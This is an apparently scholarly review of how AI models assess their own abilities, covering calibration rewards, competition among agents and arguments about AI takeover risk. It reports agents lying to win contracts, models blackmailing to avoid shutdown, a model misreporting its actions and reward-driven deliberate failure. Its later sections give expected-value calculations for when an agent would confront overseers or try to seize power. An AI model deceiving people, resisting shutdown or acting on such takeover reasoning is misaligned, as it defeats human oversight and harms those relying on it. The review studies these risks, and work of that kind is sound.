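The first term rewards a right answer, and the second is the Brier score for that answer. If the model's true chance of being right is p, its average reward is:

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

Suppose a model's expected reward is p² − (q − p)², where p is its chance of being right and q is the confidence it states. The reward is highest when q equals p. A model with a 70 percent chance of being right earns 0.49 on average if it states 70 percent confidence, and 0.40 if it states either 40 or 100 percent. A model that states its true chance earns p², so it also does best to give the answer most likely to be right.

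On the questions with missing paragraphs, the model trained with this reward had a calibration error of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the model trained on right answers alone. AUROC was 0.69 compared with 0.50, so the model had learned to tell its better answers from its worse ones, not just how often it was right overall. Accuracy was slightly lower, at 62.1 percent compared with 63.0. On the six other sets, the calibration error was 0.21 compared with 0.46, and accuracy was slightly higher. Most of the improvement came from the reward, since asking the model trained on right answers alone to think about its uncertainty first lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

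Part of what the model learned may be about the questions, since it can detect a missing paragraph without any information about its own ability. But the reward also helped on math problems, where nothing was missing. Calibration error there was 0.10 instead of 0.26.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that penalties for wrong answers can lead to a similar reward. Suppose a quiz contestant states her confidence before the host draws the penalty at random. Her answer counts only if her confidence is above the threshold for that penalty, which is 75 percent for three points. She does best by stating her true chance of being right, because overstating it will sometimes make her play when the penalty is too high for her, and understating it will make her miss rounds worth playing. Her stated confidence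 also decides whether she plays, so she can't state one number and act on another.

### Whether honest confidence lowers performance

Damani and colleagues found that their calibration reward caused almost no loss of accuracy. Ma and colleagues reported a clear loss with the same reward, as did *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) for some models. The table compares accuracy after training on right answers alone and after training with the calibration reward.

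| Study | Model | Test | Right answers only | Calibration reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Questions with missing paragraphs | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Three math sets | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | Six math sets | 56.9% | 54.8% |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B | Six math sets | 66.6% | 66.0% |
| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B | Six math sets | 59.5% | 52.1% |
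| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Five math sets | 57.4% | 56.5% |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 only | 40.0% | 32.8% |
| Tan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | Hard questions with missing paragraphs | 21.0% | 20.3% |

Tan and colleagues show how a small change to the reward can severely lower accuracy. If the penalty for inaccurate confidence counts double, an honest model with probability p of answering correctly earns p − 2p(1 − p) on average, or p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 50 percent. A model with a 30 percent chance of being right would lose 0.12 on average by trying its best and reporting its confidence honestly. It could earn 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0 percent.

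Their models learned to do this. With the doubled penalty, accuracy on the hard questions with missing paragraphs fell from 21.0 to 9.6 percent, while on the easy ones it fell only from 62.7 to 53.0 percent. When the reward depended on calibration alone, with no credit for a right answer, accuracy fell almost to zero on every set. Some models ended up replying "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. This self-assessment is accurate, because the model predicts that it will fail and then does, but the model is useless.

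The doubled penalty didn't always have this effect. On one set of hard math problems, accuracy barely changed, from 32.3 to 31.9 percent, although the model's chance of solving many of them must have been below 50 percent. On another math set, accuracy fell to zero. The reward favored deliberate failure, but a model still has to come across that strategy during training.

Deliberate failure can't explain the losses in the table, because it never increases a model's reward when there is a single penalty. Test difficulty may explain some of them. Lee and Lee trained the same model on the same math problems with the same reward as Damani and colleagues, but found a larger loss. Their tests included three sets of competition problems that Damani and colleagues' tests did not. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the calibration reward improved accuracy on the three easier sets and lowered it on the two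 hardest.

One possible reason is that the calibration reward gives a model less incentive to improve on questions it usually gets wrong. An honest model earns p², so raising its chance on a question from 10 to 20 percent adds only 0.03 to its reward, while raising it from 80 to 90 percent adds 0.17. If the reward counts only right answers, both improvements add 0.1. This can't be the whole explanation, since Tan and colleagues found a loss of less than one point on their hard questions. The AIME loss may also be partly chance, because seven points is only about two of the 2024 test's 30 problems.

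The size of the accuracy loss also depends on the comparison. Across Ma and colleagues' five math sets, the model trained with the calibration reward scored 56.5 percent. The model trained on right answers alone scored 60.4 percent when it did not have to state its confidence and 57.4 percent when it did, so the loss is either 3.9 points or 0.9. Asking for a confidence seems to lower accuracy by itself, since the untrained model's score also fell, from 49.0 to 46.4 percent.

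The starting model matters too. Lee and Lee used the same data and reward for all three models, and the loss in accuracy ranged from 0.6 to 7.4 points. On other kinds of questions, the calibration reward raised accuracy for two of the three.

Ma and colleagues argue that the way the reward works during training causes a conflict between correcting overconfidence and answering accurately. A model's more confident answers are usually right more often. Training can lower an overconfident model's average confidence by getting it to state lower numbers for the same answers, but it can also do so by shifting the model toward the kinds of answers it gives with low confidence, which are more often wrong. So a reward that is highest when the model is both honest and skilled can still make it less accurate along the way.

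To prevent this, they scored the two parts of each response separately, training the answer only on correctness and the stated confidence only on its accuracy. The target for confidence included the share of the model's eight attempts that were right. This model averaged 60.8 percent across the five sets, slightly better than the 60.4 percent of the model trained on right answers alone. Its calibration error was 0.128, compared with 0.372 for the other model's stated confidence. Lee and Lee reduced the loss by also having the model rate its reasoning, but their Llama model still ended up almost three points behind.

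Accurate self-assessment therefore doesn't have to lower performance. The losses come from particular rewards, starting models and training methods, and at least one method avoids them.

### Which way training pushes

If training rewards only right answers and a model answers every question, its beliefs about its own ability don't affect its reward. A model that knows it has a 10 percent chance of being right and guesses anyway earns as much as one that wrongly believes it has a 90 percent chance. But if a model declines whenever it puts its chance below 50 percent, training could raise its score either by removing that habit or by inflating its confidence. GPT-5-mini stopped declining as soon as the instructions told it to guess, which suggests that its rule for answering is separate from its estimate of its chances. Training can change such a model's rule without changing its estimate.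 If a model couldn't change its rule, the same reward would favor overestimating its chances.

Training can also favor error directly. GRPO's division by the standard deviation rewards overconfidence that doesn't improve accuracy. Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that are highest for honest answers but penalize slight overconfidence less than slight underconfidence, and others that penalize slight underconfidence less. A model that learned perfectly would be honest under all of them. Because training is imperfect, their models mostly erred in the direction that was penalized less.

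Damani and colleagues' reward favors accurate self-assessment, but most strongly on the kind of question the model trained on. On other kinds of questions, the model's calibration error was 0.21, less than half that of a model rewarded only for right answers but seven times its own error on the kind it trained on. All of these experiments used open models with at most about eight billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems.

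It is harder to tell what the leading developers reward. GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63 percent of the factual questions when scoring wasn't mentioned, so some part of its training presumably favored admitting doubt. But Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration score in the published reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, although each gave results on dozens of other tests. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 had included a calibration score.

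## Whether competition between AI agents and developers favors accurate self-models

Which AI agents become common depends on more than training. Developers release some versions and abandon others, customers keep some products and cancel others, and some agents now compete with each other for work. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) lists such selection pressures among seven factors that can make groups of AI agents fail, partly because competition can favor undesirable dispositions. An inaccurate self-model might be one such disposition.

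### What selection needs to change a trait

Suppose a farmer wants sheep with longer wool. Her flock's wool averages 10 centimeters, and the sheep she breeds from average 12. The difference of 2 centimeters is the selection differential. Heritability is the share of that difference that reaches the lambs. If it is 0.3, the lambs' wool will average 10.6 centimeters:

change per generation = heritability × selection differential

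If a breeder chooses sheep without regard to wool, the selection differential is about zero. If wool length depends only on the pasture, heritability is zero. In both cases the lambs' wool will be no longer than their parents'.

In AI agents, the trait could be how much they overrate themselves. When a company runs more copies of a popular agent, every copy has the same self-model, so heritability is as high as it can be. Hammond and colleagues note how easily such software can multiply. Heritability is probably lower from one model to the next, because developers change the training.

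### When self-assessment has no effect on results

In *Self-Reports Are Not Verification*, Enrong Pan, Ryan Zhou and Ting Hu measured the selection differential and heritability of accurate self-reports. Their language models played Contexto, a game that ranks each guess by how similar its use is to that of a hidden word, with the hidden word at rank 1. For each candidate, a model proposed a category and three words, and stated the chance that its best word would rank in the top 100. A program kept the five candidates with the best ranks, and the model varied them to make the next generation, for up to 50 generations.

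All three models that ran the evolutionary search were badly overconfident. In one of the experiment's 12,249 confidence reports, a model put its chance at 80 percent when the hidden word was "fever", but its best word ranked 5,053rd.

| Model | Average stated chance | Share that reached the top 100 | Overstated by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 14B | 47.7% | 10.0% | 4.8 |
| Gemma-4 12B | 75.3% | 12.3% | 6.1 |
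| Ministral-3 14B | 67.9% | 7.3% | 9.3 |

One bad forecast is weak evidence about a model's self-model, since the model has no access to the hidden word. But a model that misses nine times in ten and still gives itself about a 50% chance is also wrong about its own record. This problem persisted even when Qwen could see its record. In a version without the evolutionary search, it saw all its earlier guesses with their ranks, and its calibration error was slightly larger than with the search (0.42 against 0.38).

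Pan and colleagues measured the selection differential by comparing candidates that the program kept with candidates it discarded, matched by generation and by their parents' ranks. Over 1,214 rounds of selection, the stated chances of the kept candidates were off by 0.039 more than those of the discarded ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The models had also predicted whether each word would land in the top 10, the top 100, the top 500 or beyond, and the kept candidates' predictions were off by 0.146 fewer categories. These differences point in opposite directions, and either could easily be due to chance.

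There was also no clear evidence that the errors were heritable. Across 1,018 parent-offspring pairs, the correlation between their errors was −0.02 for the stated chances and 0.06 for the categories. But selection did improve the guesses. On one target, the median search took 446 guesses when the program kept the best candidates and 1,828 when it kept candidates at random.

The design made this result likely. The program selected on rank alone, so a model's forecast couldn't help or harm a candidate. Every candidate came from the same unchanging network, and only the categories and words evolved. A parent passed on its stated reasons but not its stated confidence. When the researchers replaced those reasons with unrelated text, filler or nothing in 754 cases, they detected no change in how good the next guesses were.

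The experiment shows that selecting for results doesn't improve self-assessment as a side effect. It doesn't show what happens when self-assessment affects results, or when the models differ in how accurately they assess themselves. The models were also small, with 12 to 14 billion parameters.

The obvious remedy is to select for accurate reports as well, but Pan and colleagues warn that this could make the reports less reliable. If an agent's stated chance of success affects its survival, the search will optimize that number too. They suggest grading reports on guesses that don't affect selection, but they haven't tried it. A score that is highest for an honest forecast, like the reward Damani and colleagues used in training, should reduce this risk.

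### Agents that revise their own strategies

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had AI agents compete for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. In one, a clothing brand needs an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder meets the budget but needs 21 days, and the other needs 10 days but charges at least $6,500. GPT-4o plays the client, whose only information about the bidders comes from the bidders themselves. A second instance of GPT-4o, given each bidder's true abilities and prices, counts the false claims.

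After competing, an agent read through what had happened, worked out why it had won or lost, and rewrote its own instructions. It did this once. The table shows the results when nobody had mentioned deception to the agents.

| Model | Wins before | Wins after | False claims per contest before | False claims per contest after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 8% | 44% | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 20% | 3.0 | 3.4 |
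| Kimi-K2 | 2% | 32% | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5 | 6% | 48% | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Grok-4 | 10% | 40% | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 36% | 3.1 | 3.5 |

Wins rose about sixfold on average, while false claims rose by about a tenth. The share of messages that contained a falsehood rose more, from 48 to 63 percent. Before the revision, the agents already lied in nearly nine contests out of ten, so the extra lies probably explain only part of the improvement. The agents may have learned which lies the client wanted to hear, or how to present an offer.

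Before the revision, the two bidders together won less than a tenth of the contests, which is also odd because the client's instructions told it to name a winner. The client seems to have turned both of them down most of the time, so part of what the agents learned may have been how to get the client to accept an offer at all.

In ten of the scenarios, Ying and colleagues also steered some agents during the revision, telling one group that lying would ruin its reputation and another that strict truthfulness was a disadvantage. An agent didn't need much deception to win. Gemini won every contest after the advice to be honest, though it still made more than five false claims per contest. Kimi won 90 percent after the advice to deceive. When agents took strategies learned in one scenario into nine new ones, Qwen won all nine with the deceptive strategy and two-thirds with the honest one.

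### Whether competition made the agents deceive themselves

The bidding experiment also tested whether the agents knew they were lying. After the contests, the researchers asked them to judge their own statements and compared the answers with the auditor's. Agents that had revised their strategies without steering recognized all of their deception, as did the agents advised to be honest. Among the agents advised to deceive, Gemini recognized 67 percent and Qwen 70 percent. None of them mistook an honest statement for a deceptive one.

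Ying and colleagues conclude that under sustained competitive pressure, the habit of justifying lies "can escalate into self-deception". Their comparison doesn't support this. All the groups competed, but the lapse into self-deception appeared only in agents that had read that ethics came second to victory. The pressure also wasn't sustained, since each agent revised its strategy only once. The agents that hadn't read this message learned from competing to lie knowingly. In their written reflections, Gemini explicitly chose deception in 80 percent of turns and Qwen in 60 percent.

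The steered agents may not have been deceiving themselves. An agent that has permission to mislead may stop counting a bluff as deception. Kimi, for example, admitted giving misleading information but called it bluffing, a normal part of bargaining. Alternatively, an agent ordered to win at all costs may lie to the examiner too. It would be better to ask the bidder on the online shop how many days it actually needs, without using the word "deception". An agent that answered 14 would have a false self-model, while one that answered 21 would only have a loose definition of honesty.

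No test showed that failing to recognize their lies helped the agents win. Showing this would require comparing agents that recognized their lies with agents that used the same strategy but didn't recognize them. Trivers's hypothesis gives little reason to expect a difference, because the client saw only text and the agents that recognized every lie were already winning.

### Pressure to persuade

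The bidders changed their instructions but not their underlying models. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained the models themselves to win over an audience. For each product, a model wrote two sales pitches, and 20 simulated customers chose between them. Training then made the model more likely to write pitches like the winner. The researchers did the same with election messages and social media posts, using Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, two small open models.

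After training, Llama's sales pitches beat the untrained model's in about 56 percent of comparisons. Real people also preferred the trained model's pitch, in 520 of 925 cases. Some pitches became less truthful. One described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't specify the material.

The increase in false sales claims was small. The number of Llama's pitches that misrepresented the product rose from about 23 in 1,024 to 25 or 27, depending on the training method. El and Zou summarize the result as a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method with the 6.3 percent gain raised deception by 5.7 percent. Qwen's false pitches rose from about 9 to 13 or 15, although its sales hardly improved.

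Other tasks gave larger but less consistent effects. The rate of false claims in Qwen's social media posts rose from 1.7 percent to as much as 4.8 percent, while the rate in Llama's posts fell. With a second simulated audience, false sales claims still rose on average, but election disinformation did not. Training for persuasion can therefore produce falsehoods, but how many depends heavily on the model, the task and the audience.

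These models were selling other people's products. An AI agent that sells its own services faces the same pressure to exaggerate about itself, most easily about how likely it is to succeed. But the training rewarded what the models wrote, so it would reward a false belief only if the belief produced better pitches than knowing exaggeration did.

The pitches also differed in many ways, so the preference for them doesn't show that people like a confident AI. Dufner and colleagues found that people who overrate themselves impress only strangers.

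To test whether the same holds for AI, a company could show users answers from two systems that are equally good but express different degrees of certainty. It would record which system each user chose on the first day and again after a month of finding out which answers were right. If users treat AI systems as they treat people, the more confident system's lead should shrink.

### AI systems that design their successors

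AI systems already write much of the code that goes into newer ones. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models selection among systems that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each line of successors receives. Biological mutations are small and random, but a designed successor can differ greatly from its parent.

Harris starts from the Price equation, a result in evolutionary biology that splits any change in a population's average trait into two parts:

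change in average = (average after selection − average before) + average change from parent to successor

Overconfidence can decline even when selection favors it, if systems design successors that are less overconfident than they are. Suppose half of all systems overestimate their chances of success by 20 percentage points and the other half are accurate, so the average overestimate is 10 points. The overconfident half impresses people and gets 60 percent of the computing power, which raises the average, weighted by computing power, to 12. If each system then designs a successor that is a quarter less overconfident, the average falls to 9.

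The long-run winner may also differ from the early leader. Harris shows that a system's lasting success depends on how fast its line of descendants grows, averaged over many generations. An overconfident system might attract more computing power now but overlook weaknesses it should fix in its successors. Suppose its line grows by 50 percent a generation for three generations and then stops growing, while an accurate system's line grows by 20 percent every generation. By then the overconfident line is about twice as large, but the accurate line overtakes it in the seventh generation. The example assumes that a system that knows its weaknesses designs better successors, which is plausible but needs evidence.

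Harris also asks what happens when a system can gain computing power both by being capable and by deceiving the people who evaluate it:

fitness = contribution from capability + contribution from deception

If capability can add at most 10 to a system's fitness and deception at most 3, only a system with the maximum of both reaches 13. Harris proves that the population approaches that maximum under certain conditions, mainly that fitness has an upper limit, that every system has some minimum chance of producing a copy that only ever copies itself, and that capability and deception are inherited independently.

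A system that lies about its ability and one that sincerely overrates itself would contribute equally to the second term if evaluators believed them equally. So the model predicts more misleading claims about ability, but not whether the systems making those claims will believe them. It also leaves out how evaluators would react. People who had paid for several disappointing systems would presumably discount the next one's claims.

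Harris suggests replacing human judgment with objective tests, such as performance on a well-defined task. Systems might still find ways to cheat on the tests, but charming the evaluator would no longer help them.

### Who pays when the agent fails

Customers who can tell whether the work is good can provide their own objective test. Whether this test rewards accurate self-models depends on who bears the losses from a failure.

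Suppose half the jobs that customers offer a bookkeeping agent are easy and half are hard, and the agent succeeds at 90 percent of the easy ones and 20 percent of the hard ones. An overconfident version thinks it will succeed at nearly everything and takes every job. A candid version knows its chances and declines the hard jobs. A third version also knows its chances, but takes any job that makes money for its developer. The table shows the developer's average earnings per job offered.

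| Terms | Overconfident | Candid | Accurate, takes whatever pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer pays $10 whatever happens | $10.00 | $5.00 | $10.00 |
| Customer pays $10 only for success | $5.50 | $4.50 | $5.50 |
| Developer also pays the customer $10 for each failure | $1.00 | $4.00 | $4.00 |

When customers bear the cost of failures, the overconfident agent earns more than the candid one, so a developer that kept whichever version earned more would keep the overconfident one. If the developer has to pay for failures, the overconfident agent loses money on every hard job, and the candid agent earns more.

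The last column shows the accurate counterpart, which does at least as well in every row. Under the first two sets of terms, it takes jobs it will probably fail, which it can do only if customers don't ask about its chances or it is willing to lie to them.

The agent's beliefs matter here because it decides which jobs to take. In the word-guessing experiment, the game graded every guess exactly, but the model couldn't pass on a turn or hand it to someone else. Its confidence didn't affect any decision, so selection didn't favor accurate confidence.

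### Customers who come back

Suppose the bookkeeping customers pay the same amount for every job and leave after a failure. The overconfident agent fails 45 percent of its jobs, so each customer brings it 1 / 0.45 = 2.2 jobs on average. The candid agent fails 10 percent of the jobs it accepts, so each customer brings it 10 jobs on average. To earn as much, the overconfident agent would have to attract 4.5 times as many new customers.

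But customers may also leave when an agent turns them down. If a share x of them do, the candid agent gets:

jobs per customer = 0.5 / (0.05 + 0.5x)

This falls to 2.2 when x is 35 percent. If more than 35 percent of customers leave after a refusal, the overconfident agent earns more per customer, even though all of its customers eventually leave disappointed.

Hidden failures further weaken the incentive for accuracy. If customers notice only half of the failures, the break-even point drops from 35 to 17.5 percent. Customers notice at once when a program crashes, but a bookkeeping mistake may surface only at a tax audit years later. So repeat business favors accuracy most when customers can see mistakes quickly and don't mind hearing "I can't do this one".

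Companies that sell AI agents could measure these quantities from their own records. They know how many customers cancel after a failed task and how many cancel after a refusal.

### Tests before release

A developer can also withhold an inaccurate agent from release. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short on safety. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026), OpenAI's safety head, Saachi Jain, said the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within the scope its users had authorized and one on reporting the actions it had taken.

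The second evaluation is directly relevant to self-models because an agent's record of what it has done is part of its self-model. The model may have knowingly misreported its actions, or it may have lost track of them. A test that compares reports with actions catches both, so the difference doesn't matter for selection. Canceling a release is also a much stronger pressure than customers gradually leaving, because it removes every copy at once.

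Testing a model against its predecessor keeps self-reports from getting worse but doesn't require them to be good. The evaluations Jain described covered what the model had done, not how well it could predict its success at the next task, so an agent that reports its past actions honestly might still be wildly optimistic about future ones. Testing also takes time, and a competitor that skips it can sell to customers who would otherwise have bought the delayed model, unless the law or the customers demand the same standard.

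### When each pressure should win

Competition should favor accurate self-models in work such as software repair on a monthly subscription, where tests catch many mistakes quickly, customers can cancel, and the agent can pass a hard task to a stronger model. Inflated claims should do best where customers choose once, pay in advance and can't judge the result for years. An agent bidding to write a ten-year business plan is in that position, much like the bidders that never had to deliver the online shop.

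Even there, inflated claims don't require a false self-model, since a bidder that knows it needs 21 days can still promise 14. A false belief has an advantage over a lie when someone can detect lies, as with the interviewer who could read Nina's thoughts. A developer that screens agents only for signs of lying, and sells them to customers who can't check the work, therefore creates selection pressure for agents that are honestly wrong about themselves.

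## What inaccurate self-models change in arguments about AI risk

The danger an honestly mistaken agent poses depends on what it gets wrong about itself, because the main argument that AI could be dangerous relies on only some parts of an agent's self-model.

### Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith breaks the argument into six claims about what will happen by 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they have strategic awareness.
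2. People have strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to use.
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, and together they cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
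6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance that all six would come true at about 5 percent. A year later he raised it to more than 10 percent.

Strategic awareness is the condition that bears most directly on self-models. It requires "reasonable accuracy" about the effects of gaining and keeping power. Carlsmith allows the model to be imperfect if it is "close enough to make no predictive difference", so that someone who assumed it was accurate would still predict the agent's behavior correctly.

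Suppose an agent believes that it runs on a computer in Ohio, but the computer is in Oregon. If people can switch off either machine, the error doesn't change how the agent will try to avoid being switched off, and the agent passes Carlsmith's test. If the agent plans to protect itself by bribing a guard at the Ohio building, the error matters because that guard is at the wrong building.

For Carlsmith, a strategically aware agent can answer questions about as well as humans can, including what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off. People often overrate their chances, so an agent could do the same and still meet this standard. It could also be right about what it would do with more computing power but wrong about its chance of getting any.

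### Which self-beliefs the argument needs

Carlsmith expects agents with bad goals to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. In one of his examples, an AI system manages an electrical grid for two towns. Its designers want it to supply both, but its goals are flawed, and in certain storms it sends electricity only to town A. As described, the system doesn't seek power over people. But if it plans ahead, it may notice that town A will lose electricity if the engineers disconnect the system, and this gives it a reason to resist them.

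The system needs very little self-knowledge to have that reason. It has to understand roughly that its plans will fail if someone stops it, but not how good it is at managing a grid, why it favors town A, or how its network reaches a decision. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) similarly argues that an agent with almost any goal would benefit from even a slightly smaller chance of being destroyed or having its goals changed, and that reducing this chance need not take many resources.

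Experiments are consistent with this. Carlsmith describes simple AI agents that OpenAI trained to play hide-and-seek, which learned to grab and lock blocks and ramps even though they were rewarded only for hiding or finding. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) cites tests by Lynch and colleagues in which agents built on models from all the leading providers resorted to blackmail, in up to 96 percent of cases, to avoid being shut down. Language models often misjudge their own abilities and behavior, but that did not stop these agents from acting to protect themselves.

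Succeeding at a risky plan takes much more self-knowledge than having a reason to try it:

| Part of the self-model | To have a reason to keep power | To succeed at a risky bid for power |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and situation | A rough idea that people can stop it | An accurate picture of what it can reach and who is watching |
| Control over outcomes | A rough idea that results depend on it | An accurate picture of which results it can change |
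| Ability | Not needed | Needed to choose the plan and the time |
| Track record | Not needed | Useful as evidence of ability |
| Motives and values | Not needed | Mostly not needed |
| Inner workings | Not needed | Needed to modify itself, or to hide from people who can read its internal activity |

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) lists one precondition of the argument for existential risk that concerns self-knowledge: some AI systems know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. An agent needs this knowledge if it plans to behave well while developers test it and seek power later, but not if it simply resists whenever someone tries to disconnect it.

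The agent can also be wrong about its motives. The grid system might describe itself as serving both towns equally, but its plans would still favor town A in a storm because its actual goal drives its planning. Likewise, the manager who promotes his friends and believes he promotes on merit will still fight to keep his job.

An agent that is unsure of its goals may still have a reason to seek power. *Will misaligned AIs know that they're misaligned?*, an exploratory forum post, compares such an agent to someone who isn't sure she will ever want children but freezes her eggs to keep the option. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it will turn out to have some long-term goal. If influence would be worth 100 units to it in that case and nothing otherwise, the expected value of influence is 10 units now. The agent then has a reason to acquire influence if doing so means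 giving up less than 10 units of value.

An agent's false belief about its motives could weaken its incentive to resist its developers if it uses that belief when it chooses what to do. An agent that believes it would never resist them might reject a plan to do so because it seems out of character, just as a person who is called generous may become more generous. So whether the error matters depends on whether the agent's choices come from its description of itself or from goals that the description gets wrong.

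An agent's errors about its own abilities can make it more or less likely to seek power. Carlsmith expects an agent with bad goals to seek power when it can tell from its models that power would serve those goals. An agent that overrates itself sees opportunities that don't exist, while one that underrates itself misses real ones. If an agent could escape its developers' control nine times in ten but thinks the chance is one in twenty, it will probably never try, and its developers may never learn what it wanted.

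### Overreach

Suppose an agent with bad goals believes it has a 95 percent chance of seizing power, but its true chance is 30 percent. It acts now, with a 70 percent chance of failing. An agent with the same goals and an accurate self-model waits until its chance of success reaches 90 percent, so it has only a 10 percent chance of failing. The overconfident agent is therefore more likely to warn people by failing, but it also makes its attempt earlier.

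*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an agent that can keep working under human overseers, who may shut it down, or pay a cost to confront them. The model assumes that confrontation always succeeds, so the agent's opinion of its own chances plays no part. A simplified example shows what happens when confrontation can fail. The agent earns 1 point a day and counts each day as worth 99 percent of the day before, so working forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100 points. Confrontation costs 10 points. If it succeeds, nobody can shut the agent down again, and if it fails, the agent earns nothing more. With a daily chance p of a shutdown and a chance s that confrontation succeeds:

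value of continuing to work = 1 / (1 − 0.99 × (1 − p))

value of confronting = 100 × s − 10

If p is 1 percent, continuing to work is worth about 50 points, so confrontation is the better choice only when s is above 60 percent. The overconfident agent thinks confrontation is worth 100 × 0.95 − 10 = 85 points and goes ahead. At its true chance of 30 percent, confrontation is worth 20 points, so it has made a bad mistake by its own standards. If its true chance were 85 percent, it would make the same choice as an accurate agent. An error about ability makes a predictive difference, in Carlsmith's sense, only when the threshold lies between the belief and the truth.

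Now suppose p is 10 percent a day. Continuing to work is worth only about 9 points, and the threshold for confrontation falls to 19 percent. An accurate agent that knows it has a 30 percent chance will now confront its overseers as well. Two forum posts describe similar situations. *Can the AI afford to wait?* argues that waiting may be risky for an AI system that is hiding its intentions, so earlier, less capable systems might try to seize power. *A “weak” AGI may attempt an unlikely-to-succeed takeover* considers a system that has goals and understands its situation but isn't capable enough to win quickly and reliably. A failed attempt therefore doesn't prove that the agent had a false self-model, because it may have known it would probably fail and judged waiting to be worse.

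This also affects how people should respond to a failed attempt. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a possible security dilemma, in which humans fear that AI will gain the upper hand while AI expects humans to try to shut it down. In the example, a crackdown that raised the daily chance of a shutdown from 1 to 10 percent would give an accurate agent with a 30 percent chance of success a reason to act when it had none before, unless the crackdown also lowered that chance below 19 percent.

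### Why the first attempt may come from an overconfident agent

When many agents are deciding when to act, the first to move is likely to be one that overrates itself. Bayesian Investor's *Will an overconfident AGI mistakenly expect to conquer the world?* (2023) argues that leading AI systems will vary widely in how well they judge their own abilities, so one may wrongly believe it can take over the world before any of them can. The blogger puts the chance of something like this at more than 10 percent, assuming that AI progress doesn't speed up dramatically and that several developers are close to the front. The possible outcomes range from a useful warning to the end of life on Earth.

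titotal (2024), in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, illustrates the effect with a simulation. A thousand AI systems secretly plan to defeat humanity, and each needs ten years of preparation to have a good chance. Each estimates how long it needs. The estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of two years. Most systems are close to the truth, but the first attack comes from whichever has the lowest estimate, and the most common time for it is about 3.8 years. With ten systems instead of a thousand, the most common time is about 7.5 years, which is still too early. Only with three does the first attack have a decent chance of coming on time.

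In a second version, developers release the systems over five years. Better systems need less preparation and estimate it more accurately. The median first attack comes after 1.7 years and is 7.6 years too early, because the worst forecasters are released first.

No system in the first simulation tends to overrate itself. Their errors cancel out across the group, but the most optimistic system acts first. This result depends on the errors being independent. If the thousand systems are copies of one model, they may all make the same error, leaving the simulation with one estimate rather than a thousand. Half the time that estimate would be too high, and every copy would wait longer than it needed to. Many AI agents now run on a small number of models, so there could be far fewer independent estimates than agents.

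An agent that knew its estimate might be wrong could also wait longer to be safe. titotal accepts that some would, but doubts that all would, since an agent that waits may be discovered or overtaken by a stronger rival.

Carlsmith, however, suggests in a footnote that an agent may need much the same understanding to see the benefits of power as to see the danger of getting caught. If so, agents could learn to avoid failed attempts almost as soon as they become interested in power, and people would see few or no warnings. An agent doesn't need a precise forecast to avoid a hopeless attempt. A prisoner who misjudges his chances of escape by 30 percentage points can still see that he won't get past a locked gate and four guards. Poor calibration therefore makes failed attempts more likely mainly when the odds are not obviously hopeless.

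### What a failed attempt is worth

Whether overconfident agents make the world safer depends on what would have happened without them. Suppose a patient, accurate agent waits until its chance of success is 90 percent, and people may discover and stop it in the meantime. Now add an overconfident agent that acts first, when its true chance of success is 30 percent. If it fails, people either ignore the warning or use it to prevent every later attempt. The table gives the chance that one of the agents succeeds.

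| Chance that people stop the patient agent while it waits | Patient agent only | Overconfident agent first, people ignore the warning | Overconfident agent first, people prevent later attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 72% | 80% | 30% |
| 50% | 45% | 62% | 30% |
| 80% | 18% | 43% | 30% |

An early failure helps most when patient agents would usually go unnoticed and people take the warning seriously. If people would catch four out of five patient agents anyway, the overconfident agent makes the world more dangerous even if they respond perfectly to its failure. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that experts disagree about whether people would detect a misaligned AI before it took control, so nobody knows which row of the table is closest to the truth.

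titotal expects a strong response to any attack, pointing out that the Chernobyl accident held back nuclear power for decades despite a fairly low death toll. Carlsmith is less hopeful. Recognizing a problem isn't the same as solving it, and some developers may press on because they judge the risk to be lower or care more about profit. He compares this to climate change, where scientists made the first calculations of the greenhouse effect in 1896 and the problem is still growing.

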